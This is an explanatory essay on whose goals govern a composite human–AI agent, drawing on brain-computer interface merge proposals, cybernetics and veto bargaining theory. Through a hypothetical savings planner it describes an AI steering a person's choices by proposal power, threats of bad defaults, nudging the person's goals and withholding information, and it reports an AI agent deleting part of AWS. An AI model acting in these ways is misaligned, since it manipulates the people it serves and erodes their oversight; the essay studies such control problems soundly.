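# What it means for one component's goals to govern a composite agent

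## A composite agent and four tests of whose goals govern it

A composite agent is a system that acts as a unit and has parts with goals of their own. A company, for example, signs contracts as one party, even though its sales staff want to sell more and its safety staff want fewer accidents. Committees are also composite agents, and on some accounts so are ant colonies, people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, and people who work very closely with an AI system. A part is in charge if the whole pursues that part's goals. People use several tests for this, and the tests do not always pick out the same part.

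A goal is a state of the world, or a ranking of such states, that a system steers toward. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the goal is a room at 20 degrees. A component is a part of a composite agent that we can describe as having goals of its own, so a company's legal department is a component but its photocopier is not. A component governs the composite when the composite pursues that component's goals.

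A preference is a ranking of one option above another, as when a traveller would rather take the train than fly. When outcomes are uncertain, theorists assign each outcome a number, called its utility, and compare options by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If arriving on time has a utility of 10 for the traveller and arriving late has a utility of 0, a train that runs on time nine days in ten has an expected utility of 9. The Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires a composite agent to prefer one option to another whenever all its components do. If both members of a couple would rather live in Lisbon than in Porto, the couple must rank Lisbon higher. The condition does not apply when they disagree.

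### Merging with AI

Whose goals govern a composite agent matters because some technologists hope to keep human goals in charge by joining people to AI systems. They would do this through a brain-computer interface, a device that records neural activity and passes it to a computer, and that in some designs also stimulates the brain. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, explained the idea to the blogger Tim Urban, who published his account in 2017 as Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. In Urban's summary, Musk sees one good option in a world made up of AI and everyone else: "To be AI." Musk argued that bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between person and machine, is very low when people type on a phone with two thumbs. If the link stays that slow, he reasoned, the AI will go ahead by itself, and the more separate it is, the more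 likely it is to turn on people. He thought a fast enough link would remove the separation. Given "tight symbiosis", the AI "wouldn’t be 'other'—it would be you", and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the brain structures behind urges such as hunger and fear.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning in a 2017 blog post. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is probably the best case. Bashkansky (2026) quotes this central step in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Torres (2026), a less sympathetic reader, contrasts the post in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* with Altman's statement of May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

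The main objection is that "merging" with AI systems is "under-defined", as a commenter wrote in *brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in ai*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Saying that two things have merged doesn't specify which goals the combined agent will pursue. When two companies merge, for example, the new firm may follow the plans of the buyer, of the firm it bought, or of neither.

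Musk compares the AI layer's relation to the cortex with the cortex's relation to the limbic system. Urban describes the ordinary struggle in which the limbic system wants to put off work and the cortex wants to do it, and observes that it feels like one person trying to be disciplined. He expects that a disagreement with the AI layer would likewise feel like thinking. That may be true, but calling both sides "you" does not settle whether the work gets done. To apply the comparison to the AI, we would need to know whether the cortex governs the limbic system or spends most of its time working out how to satisfy it, and neither Musk nor Urban says.

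Urban raised a related doubt, that a computer would still think far faster than the person attached to it. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but still called it "directionally correct". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) predicts that the human component will become "nothing but a bottleneck in the combined system", because the brain's capability stays constant while that of AI grows. Some proposals that favour augmentation make this worse. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) treats such technologies as a countermeasure against AI and prefers adding parts to the brain over replacing parts of it, because the skull limits what replacement can achieve. All the growth then happens in the added parts. Those parts do not necessarily govern the composite, though, because a slow component can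 keep control of a faster one, as shareholders who meet once a year can still dismiss the board.

As of late 2026 nobody has merged with an AI in Musk's sense, though some early hardware exists. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, got an implant in January 2024 that reads signals from his motor cortex and lets him move a cursor by thinking. After eight years of reporting on the company, Vance writes in *The Merge* that the technology is still in its "very early days". OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that it launched with $252 million. Other companies want to avoid surgery. Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted a merger of humans and AI, has become an adviser to Subsense. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining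 a Silicon Valley startup* that Subsense is developing an interface that involves snorting nanoparticles.

The step that bears most directly on who governs came in October 2026, when a Neuralink trial participant used imagined speech to direct an agent running Grok, the AI model from another of Elon Musk's ventures. The Chinese report in 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes how the participant, Kenneth, who has had the motor neuron disease ALS for seven years, imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task. The Grok agent takes over the screen and does the task, in this case opening YouTube. The demonstration was more modest than the connection of the human brain to Grok announced in the Turkish headline of Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026). Kenneth supplies one sentence of intention and the AI works out all the steps,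 whereas a person using a thought-controlled cursor has to supply every small movement, dozens or hundreds of them for one job.

That arrangement saves effort because the machine decides so much. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) expects future interfaces to depend on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, which means the AI has to fill in what the signals leave out. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes an early instance. Brad Smith, a Neuralink user who cannot speak, writes replies online with Grok's help, which makes it hard to tell what he meant to say from what Grok suggested. Bashkansky, who now works on reading thoughts without surgery at the start-up Conduit, imagines a further step on a morning in 2027. She is making coffee in a headband, her mind mostly empty, when she briefly recalls a lunch planned for the next day. The software concludes that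 she should update a chart before showing it to her guest, and it starts an agent on the task. She presents the scene as optimistic, and it may be, but it is hard to say whether she set the goal of updating the chart.

### The savings example and the four tests

In a made-up example, a person and an AI planner jointly decide, once a year, what share of the person's income to invest. The person's ideal is 30 percent, and the person likes a share less the further it is from 30 in either direction. The planner always prefers a higher share, so its ideal is 100 percent. If no proposal goes through, the outcome is the default, a share of zero.

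Below 30 percent there is nothing to argue about. Both components rank 30 above 10, so by the Pareto condition the pair must do so as well. From 30 upward each further point pleases the planner's ranking and displeases the person, and there the Pareto condition no longer helps. Four tests offer to say which of them governs:

- The component that sets the composite's goals governs it.
- The component that can block the composite's decisions governs it.
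- The component whose goals prevail when the components conflict governs it.
- The component whose preferences best explain the composite's choices governs it.

Now suppose the person began by telling the planner to provide for the person's old age. Each January the planner proposes a single figure, which the person can accept or reject, but the person cannot propose another. The person's goals govern under the first test, because the person gave the instruction, and under the second, because the person can reject any figure.

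The third test gives the opposite result. The planner does best by proposing 60 percent, which the person finds exactly as good as zero and, we assume, accepts. The person would have preferred any figure between zero and 60. So where the two disagree over 30 and 60, the planner's ranking prevails, although the planner does not get 100.

The result of the fourth test depends on what one wants to explain. If the person's ideal falls from 30 to 20, the planner's best proposal falls from 60 to 40, but if the planner's ideal falls from 100 to 80, the proposal stays at 60. One would therefore cite the person's preferences to explain why the savings rate moved over the years, and the planner's to explain why it is so far above 30.

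The results change if the person loses the right to reject. The planner then invests the whole income. Only the planner can now stop a figure from going through, its ranking wins every conflict, and its ideal predicts the outcome exactly, so the planner's goals govern by the second, third and fourth tests. The person's goals still govern by the first, because the planner is carrying out the person's instruction to provide for old age, even if the person doesn't enjoy it in the meantime. All four tests identify the composite's goals with those of a component, although a group may have goals that none of its members holds.

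### Governing, being responsible and feeling in charge

Who governs a composite is often confused with who is responsible for what it does, meaning who must answer or pay for it, and with who feels in charge. In the savings example, the person clicked "accept" every January. When the rent falls due and the money is tied up in funds, the landlord will pursue the person, not the planner. The person may also feel in charge, having approved every figure. The person can be responsible and feel in charge even though the planner's ranking explains why the rate is 60 and not 30.

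The answers can differ in other ways. A parent pays for a window that their small child broke, though the parent had no part in the child's plan to throw the ball. A customer feels strongly that they chose the more expensive television, even though a salesperson steered them towards it.

The merge proposals rely heavily on the person's feeling that the merged system's thoughts are their own. Urban writes that when the AI layer solves a problem, the person will not credit the AI but will say "I got it". Even if he is right, this tells us how the merged system would experience its own thinking, whereas Musk's case for safety depends on the system pursuing human goals, which is a claim about who governs. Urban gives a counterexample earlier in the same essay, in a list of dangers. Someone who hacked a brain interface might change a person's vote or make them want something terrible. The person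 would never know it had happened, and the wish would feel like their own.

Some medical devices already raise all these questions at once. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain implants, asks who is "in control" of a patient's behaviour when a device continuously reads the patient's emotional state and adjusts its stimulation in response. The question could be whether the patient feels like the author of the resulting behaviour, whether the doctor who chose the settings must answer for it, or whose idea of a good mood the device is steering toward. A patient who feels well could not settle the last question by introspection. The essay also describes a safeguard in an experimental implant that decodes inner speech only after the user silently thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". The passphrase gives the user the power to block the device from starting, but no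 say over how software completes a half-formed sentence once decoding is under way.

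## Who sets the goals, and who is able to carry them out

By the first test, the person's goals govern the savings pair, because the person gave the instruction to provide for old age. But people often set goals that they cannot reach. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that one has a realistic chance of reaching and that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who plans to get rich by winning the lottery is not in control either, since no honest method of playing wins reliably.

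They call whatever sets a goal an entity and whatever the entity uses to reach it a system, and they allow the two to overlap. Their running example is a delivery company. The company wants cheap and punctual deliveries, and its system consists of trucks, drivers, schedules and bonuses. The drivers set goals too, so they are components of the company as well as part of the system that it uses. To be in control, an entity must meet four requirements:

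- It can set goals, and reset them when they fail or stop being useful.
- Its system has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then starts again.
- Its system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to cope with the disturbances that the environment produces.
- The goals of its subsystems align well enough with its own, at least where they meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar does not concern the company unless he practises at the wheel.

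Any of these can fail while the others hold. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport and refuses to reset the small goal of taking that route may lose the whole holiday. A driver who steals the truck and its load has set a goal and reached it, so the driver, not the company, is in control. Chin and colleagues conclude that we always have to ask who is in control and at what level.

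In the savings pair, the person sets the goal and the planner does nearly everything else, including watching the markets, calculating and buying. The definition would count the planner as part of the person's system, and so would count the person as in control. That seems right as long as the planner's goals are close enough to the person's, but the person may be unable to check whether they are.

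### Subgoals and delegation

An entity adopts a subgoal because it serves some further goal, while a top-level goal serves no further goal of that entity. Chin and colleagues distinguish several levels of goals, from ideals through strategic and tactical goals down to operational ones such as booking a flight. A goal's level depends on whose point of view one takes. Hiring one driver is an operational matter for the company, but getting the job may be strategic for the driver.

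A component that chooses only subgoals can still come to decide most of what happens, because a goal rarely fixes the way to reach it. Suppose the person could end up with any of 256 portfolios, and 64 of them would provide for old age. The instruction to provide for old age then rules out three quarters of the possibilities. The planner picks one of four strategies, a second program picks one of four funds that fit the strategy, and a third picks one of four ways to divide the money. Together they narrow 64 outcomes to one without disobeying the instruction. With five such programs instead of three, an instruction could leave 1,024 outcomes open.

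The person has lost something only if they care which of the 64 comes about. Someone who only wants an adequate pension has lost nothing. Someone who would hate to own shares in an arms manufacturer, but didn't think to say so, has let a program two steps away make a decision that matters to them. Mistakes also build up along the chain. If each delegate has a 90 percent chance of interpreting the goal above it faithfully, independently of the others, the original goal has a 73 percent chance of surviving three steps and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten.

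AI agents already work in chains like this. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a human supplies the initial task and the agents break it up and delegate the pieces to one another. The paper attributes autonomy in means to such agents. This is weaker than autonomy in ends, which is the ability to generate one's own goals. The distinction is clear for a single agent with a single task. In a long chain, though, what one agent chooses as a means becomes the next agent's end, so most of the ends in the system are ones no human chose.

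Delegates can also influence the top-level goal. People set goals they believe are attainable, and they may rely on the planner to tell them what is attainable. Chin and colleagues warn that people who use AI tools for a long time may come to defer to them too much, which is especially troublesome for strategic goals because it can take years to find out that one was bad.

### Resetting the top goal

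One way to repair the first test is to define the governing component as the one that can reset the top-level goal. If the person tells the planner to save for a boat instead of old age, every subgoal below has to change. The delegates cannot reset the person's goals in this way, however many choices they make. This definition also distinguishes the power to change the goal from the power to approve a proposal each January.

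However, the reset has to take effect. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an AI system at great expense and later wants it to pursue a different goal. Replacing the system may cost too much, or it may be running where nobody can switch it off. The organisation can announce a new goal, but the composite goes on pursuing the old one. So the test should be whether the composite changes course when the component's goals change, and formal authority is only weak evidence that it will.

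Destroying the means to a goal is also different from resetting the goal. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of the cloud service AWS, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues describe this as an AI resetting some of AWS's goals. That seems wrong, because AWS still had the goal of keeping its service running, which is why the outage counted as a failure.

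A harder problem is that something else may have shaped the goals of the component that does the resetting. Chin and colleagues observe that people's strategic goals depend on beliefs and values they did not always consciously choose. In one of their examples, extreme online content gradually radicalises a person, who then quits a job and joins an extremist group. Nobody else reset the person's goals, but a recommendation system may have selected the content. If the recommender governs because it shaped the person's goals, then whatever shaped the recommender's goals has a stronger claim to govern, and so on back through the company that built it, the upbringing of the company's managers and eventually natural selection. Natural selection presumably does not govern what a person does, and a test that goes back that far no longer picks out any component.

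Counting only goal-setters inside the composite excludes natural selection, which is not a component of the savings pair, but it doesn't settle who governs when the components shape each other's goals. Suppose the person sets the planner's goal, and the planner sends the person an article about poor pensioners whenever the person's enthusiasm for saving fades. Each then sets the other's goal, so the chain of setters is a circle with no first member.

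A better stopping rule is to ask who can still make corrections. A parent who taught a child to be thrifty forty years ago can do nothing if the grown child takes up gambling. The planner can respond with articles every time the person has a change of mind, so the change lasts only as long as the planner lets it, and by this rule the planner governs. A drawback is that a component that implanted a goal once and then lost all influence would not govern, although many people would deny that the victim's goals were the victim's own. That problem belongs to the philosophy of manipulation.

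### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, explains a mathematical limit on the ability to carry out goals. A regulator, in his sense, is anything that keeps a quantity within an acceptable range despite disturbances. He introduces the limit with a two-player game between D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

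| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants outcome a, it answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and it always succeeds. It could force b or c just as easily.

R does worse when it has fewer moves than D. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so one response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can produce it for at most three disturbances. To deal with all 12, R must therefore accept at least 12/3 = 4 distinct outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, the minimum is r/c, rounded up.

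Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities variety, and usually measures it in logarithms. If V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>.

In bits, the example gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, or four outcomes. This illustrates Ashby's law of requisite variety.

A second form of the law covers disturbances that are not all equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain something is on average. H(D|R) is the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for someone who already knows the response. If E is the outcome, then

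H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The assumption about columns becomes the condition that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that with the response held fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of D and R equals both H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R). By the condition, it is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty of R and E and so cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law, without any assumption about which variables cause which.

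If the disturbance determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the outcome's minimum uncertainty is H(D) − H(R), as in the table game. If the regulator responds at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbances. So a regulator's variety helps only to the extent that its responses depend on the disturbances.

The condition often fails in ways that make regulation easier. A tortoise's shell reduces many different bites to much the same harmless knock, without any response from the tortoise. Ashby allows for such passive protection, or buffering, by subtracting a further term K from the minimum. But a regulator with enough variety can still fail by giving the wrong responses or by not using the ones it has. Chin and colleagues describe a heating system that could cope with a blizzard, but someone has set it never to run at full power.

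### A fast regulator and a slow one

Ashby's law lets us compare a fast component with a slow one. Suppose an AI and a person run a power grid together. One of 16 equally likely disturbances occurs each second, which is 4 bits a second, or 240 bits a minute. The AI chooses one of 8 responses every second, which gives it 180 bits a minute. The person chooses one of 8 settings once a minute, which gives 3 bits. If there is no buffering, and the same responses never turn two different minute-long sequences of disturbances into the same outcome, at least 240 − 183 = 57 bits of variety get through to the grid each minute. Without the person the minimum would be 60, and without the AI it would be 237.

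A faster connection between person and machine, of the kind Musk hopes for, would help a little. The person would contribute 6 bits at two choices a minute. To match the AI, the person would have to make 60 choices a minute, each well suited to the disturbances at that moment.

The slow regulator also reacts too late to prevent every error. In the table game, R responds before the outcome is settled, but many regulators cannot. A thermostatically controlled water bath reacts only after the temperature has begun to fall, because it cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in it. Ashby shows that a regulator working only from errors can never be perfect, because the better it keeps the outcome constant, the less information it receives, so it has to let small errors happen in order to prevent large ones.

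A person who checks the grid's voltage once a minute works from errors in this way, and the AI's skill makes the person's task even harder. Ashby remarks that a family with a skilled provider may live through hard times without noticing them. Similarly, if the AI is skilled, the voltage will look steady until the AI can no longer keep it so, and the person will have had little warning.

The person could try to control the AI by restricting what it may do. Chin and colleagues point out that this usually reduces capacity. For example, a company that gives its drivers no discretion cannot expect them to improvise. If the person cuts the AI's options on the grid from 8 to 4, the AI's contribution drops to 120 bits a minute and the minimum that gets through rises from 57 to 117.

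### Who sets the thermostat

These numbers don't show whose goal the AI is serving. A thermostat deals with draughts, open doors and cold nights all winter, while the person in the room touches the dial perhaps twice. The thermostat would score far higher than the person on a count of disturbances countered, but it keeps the room at 20 degrees because the person set the dial to 20.

Ashby covers this case by adding a controller, C, whom R must obey. If R is a perfect regulator and C names outcome a as the target, the result is a whatever D does, so R's regulation gives C complete control. In the table above, C only has to name one of three letters, which takes less than 2 bits however long the game goes on. Similarly, the person's 3 bits a minute could be enough to govern the power grid, if those bits choose the target and the AI pursues it. C can still get only what R can deliver, so a person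 with a weak boiler cannot get 25 degrees in January.

A dictator whose officials obey him is in C's position, and can set targets for thousands of regulators at once. Ashby overlooks this when he argues that, by the law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany, which people commonly call total, was "just 1 man-power". That may be right about the disturbances one man could counter by himself.

The outcome then depends on whether R obeys C, since the law of requisite variety applies equally whether R pursues C's target or one of its own. A thermostat has no other target, so the question hardly arises. Miehling and colleagues note that it has no model of what its actions lead to and cannot adapt its behaviour. The savings planner has its own target, a rate of 100 percent, and the capacity that lets it carry out the person's instruction would also help it pursue that target. Ashby left the question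 of whose target it is to others, and he assumes throughout his book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal".

### Good regulators and world models

A regulator may also need to know something about what it regulates. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) offers a theorem to this effect. People usually cite the theorem by the paper's title, but the abstract claims only that regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible are isomorphic with what they regulate, meaning that their structures match.

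Even this is stronger than what Conant and Ashby proved. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, their theorem shows only that a regulator which makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model, but the mapping can be constant. If full power is the best setting for a hut's heater in every kind of weather, a heater stuck at full power is a good regulator and, by this standard, also a model of the weather.

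Other critics agree. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in practice.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that does cover every good regulator. An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is good if there are starting points from which the system never leaves that set. The observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently, though the beliefs may be trivial. We can't use the theorem to find out whose goal a regulator serves, because the observer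 chooses the goal. Another observer could choose a different good set and attribute a different goal to the same machine.

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by asking for more than regulation. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and chooses actions to achieve it. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, the agent can observe it fully, and its rules do not change. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, then the agent's choices alone are enough to calculate an estimate P̂ such that

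|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle 101 subgoals reveals P to within about 0.075, and one that can handle 10,001 reveals it to within about 0.0075.

The method is to offer the agent a bet. The agent can start with one action and then try to make a certain transition happen at most k times in a fixed number of attempts, or start with another action and try to make it happen more than k times. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier option. If an experimenter raises k step by step and the agent switches at around 30 in 100 attempts, the transition's probability is about 0.3. The agent must have learned how its environment works, whether or not anyone built a model into it.

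The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. For agents with longer horizons, the result seems fairly robust. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that agents can observe only in part.

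A planner that can reliably carry out long-term instructions will therefore know a good deal about the world, probably more than the person instructing it, so it is well placed to choose subgoals. But in the theorem, someone gives the agent its goal, and the agent's knowledge is the same whichever goal it is given. What the planner has learned in order to provide for the person's old age would be equally useful for investing the whole income.

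## Proposing options and vetoing them

Under the second test, a component governs if it can block the composite's decisions. The test is appealing when one component knows much more than another, because rejecting a plan takes less knowledge than making one. How much control a veto gives depends on who makes the proposals and what happens after a rejection.

Romer and Rosenthal developed the standard model of this situation with school budgets in mind, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In Oregon, for example, a school board that wanted to spend more than a legal limit had to put its budget to a local vote every year. Economists often assumed that such votes would produce the budget the median voter wanted, meaning the voter in the middle when everyone is ranked by how much they want to spend. Two candidates competing for office would both have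 to offer that amount, but a school board has no competitor who could propose it instead. Voters have to choose between the board's figure and the default, and a board that wants a large budget can take advantage of that.

### What a vetoer will accept

Suppose there is one proposer and one vetoer. The vetoer's ideal outcome is t, the default is q and the proposal is p. The vetoer's loss is quadratic, meaning that it equals the square of the distance between the outcome and t, so an outcome twice as far away is four times as bad. The vetoer accepts if the proposal is no worse than the default:

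(p − t)² ≤ (q − t)².

Moving everything to the left and factorising gives

(p − q)(p + q − 2t) ≤ 0.

When the default is lower than the vetoer's ideal, this holds for every p from q up to 2t − q. That upper limit is as far above the vetoer's ideal as the default is below it. A proposer who wants more than t therefore proposes 2t − q, or its own ideal if that is lower. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) derives the same range from a loss equal to the distance. The range is the same because a vetoer who knows its own ideal only has to see which option is closer to it.

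In the savings example, the person's ideal is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the default is 0 and the planner's ideal is 1, so the limit is 2 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.6, or 60 percent. The person's loss is 0.3² = 0.09 with or without the agreement, while the planner's falls from 1 to 0.16, so the planner gets all the benefit of the agreement.

If they swap roles, the person proposes and the planner can only accept or reject. The planner would rather have any positive rate up to 1 than no saving, so the person proposes 0.3 and gets it. The savings rate has halved, although the components, their preferences and the default are the same as before. The planner still does better than under the default, with a loss of 0.49 instead of 1, but only by luck, since the person would have chosen 0.3 even if the planner had no veto.

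### How much the default matters

A veto guarantees that the vetoer ends up no worse off than under the default, so it offers very little protection if the default is terrible. Suppose that rejecting the planner's figure now freezes the person's accounts for a year, leaving the person to live on old savings, and that this is as bad for the person as a savings rate of −1. The highest rate the person will accept is now 2 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.6, which is more than the planner wants. The planner proposes 1 and the person accepts, so the outcome is the same as it would be without a veto.

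| Default | Highest rate the person accepts | Outcome | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.49 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Without a veto, the person's loss would be 0.49 in every row. So the veto reduces the loss by 0.40 when the default is 0, and does not reduce it when the default is −0.4 or lower.

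The table also illustrates how voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them, a result that seemed perverse to Romer and Rosenthal. If the person lets the planner invest 20 percent of the income without permission but keeps a veto over anything above that, the savings rate falls from 60 percent to 40. Rejecting the planner's figure now leaves savings at 20 percent instead of zero, so the planner has less to threaten the person with.

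For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that zero-base budgeting would restrain the American government. Under this reform, which Congress was then considering, each agency's budget would periodically go back to zero and the agency would have to justify all of it again. An agency that Congress was unwilling to close might get more money as a result. They also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on the new one, although by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the old one.

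In their model the law fixes the default, and the proposer cannot change it. A proposer who could choose the default would be much more powerful, provided that others believed the threat to impose a bad one. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, describe a case where such a threat usually isn't credible. If Congress and the president have not agreed on an agency's budget when the new financial year begins, its funding formally drops to zero. The committee that writes the budget could threaten to let this happen. But its members rarely want the agency to close either, so Congress passes a stopgap bill, typically at last year's rate or the rate in the new bill, whichever is lower. A planner's threat to freeze the accounts is also hard to believe if a freeze would hurt the planner too.

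When the default is low, a veto helps only someone who wants less. A president who wants to spend less than Congress can threaten to reject the bill, but one who wants to spend more cannot, because a rejection would bring even less. Kiewiet and McCubbins examined 43 federal programs and agencies in the decades after the Second World War and found strong support for this prediction. Presidents' requests influenced budgets much more when the president wanted less than Congress did. When the default is high, the veto instead helps a president who wants more. Farm price supports, for example, would revert to the generous levels of a 1938 law. In the savings pair, the default is zero, so the person can use a veto to avoid saving too much but not to make the planner save enough. If the planner's ideal were 0.1, it would propose 0.1 and the person would have to accept.

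### Vetoes that nobody uses

The person never rejects anything in these examples, because the planner knows the limit and stays within it. Twenty years of records would therefore show no vetoes, whether the default was 0 or −1. Yet the veto gives the person power when the default is 0, since the rate would be 1 without it, and none when the default is −1. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't infer how much power a veto gives from how often it is used.

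A better measure compares the outcome with what would have happened if there had been no veto. Cameron and McCarty suggest a way to do this for the American presidency. Some historians of the office argue that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries a norm kept presidents from using the veto except to defend the Constitution. If so, Congress should have passed more laws that the president opposed before the norm broke down than afterwards.

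Vetoes do occur when the proposer is unsure what the vetoer wants. If the planner wrongly believes that the person's ideal is 0.35, it will propose 0.7, and the person will reject it. A run of vetoes may therefore be a sign that the proposer has poor information about the vetoer's preferences.

If both sides know each other's preferences, the person can't get better offers later by rejecting the planner's figures for a few years. Cameron and McCarty report a proof of this by the political scientist David Primo. In the final round the person has no later offer to wait for and accepts 0.6. Both sides know this in the round before, so a rejection there would gain the person nothing, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Primo proved that the result also holds when there is no final round, and however patient the two sides are. It may fail if the planner is uncertain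 about the person's ideal, because a rejection could then convince the planner that the ideal is lower than it thought.

Counting the components that hold vetoes can be misleading too. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The planner is therefore one as well, since it can block change by proposing nothing. Change generally becomes harder as veto players become more numerous or move further apart, but adding one whose ideal lies between those of two others makes no difference. If the person's spouse also had a veto and an ideal of 0.4, they would accept anything up to 0.8, so the planner would still propose 0.6. A spouse with an ideal of 0.2 would bring the rate down to 0.4. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis adds that the right to propose matters less when fewer options can replace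 the status quo. With a default of 0.5, the planner wants a higher rate and the person wants a lower one, so the rate stays at 0.5 whichever of them proposes.

### Choosing what the vetoer learns

So far we have assumed that the person knows exactly what rate is best. But the best rate depends on things like future rents and how long the person will live, and the planner may be the one who can investigate them. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a proposer who also chooses what the vetoer learns. At first, neither side knows the vetoer's ideal, θ. The proposer can commission any test of θ, but must commit to the test and report the result truthfully.

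With quadratic loss and a default of 0, the vetoer accepts p if the average of (p − θ)² is no greater than the average of θ². When one expands the square, the θ² terms cancel, which leaves

p² − 2pE[θ] ≤ 0,

where E[θ] is the average value of θ given what the vetoer has learned. The vetoer therefore accepts any positive proposal up to 2E[θ]. A person who knows only that the best rate is 0.3 on average will accept 0.6, as before.

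Suppose the person's ideal is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the planner reveals nothing, it can get 0.6 for certain. If it reveals the truth, it gets 0.2 when the ideal is 0.1 and 1 when the ideal is 0.5. The average is still 0.6, but a planner with quadratic loss is risk-averse, and its average loss doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. So it does best to keep the person uninformed. Kim and colleagues prove that a risk-averse proposer can never gain from a test if the vetoer's ideal is certain to be at or above the default.

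A test can help when the vetoer's ideal might lie on the other side of the default. A person with a negative ideal would rather spend old savings than add to them. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Its average is 0, so a person who learns nothing will reject every positive rate, and the planner's loss is 1.

If the person privately learns their exact ideal, the planner's best proposal is 2/3. The person accepts it when the ideal is at least 1/3, which happens one time in three, and the planner's average loss is 0.70. The planner can do better with a test that reveals only whether the ideal is above −1/3. When it is, the ideal averages 1/3, so the person accepts the same proposal of 2/3. This happens two times in three, and the average loss falls to 0.41. The planner gains by withholding information from the person. For example, someone whose ideal is 0 would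 accept 2/3 after this test but would reject it if they knew their ideal.

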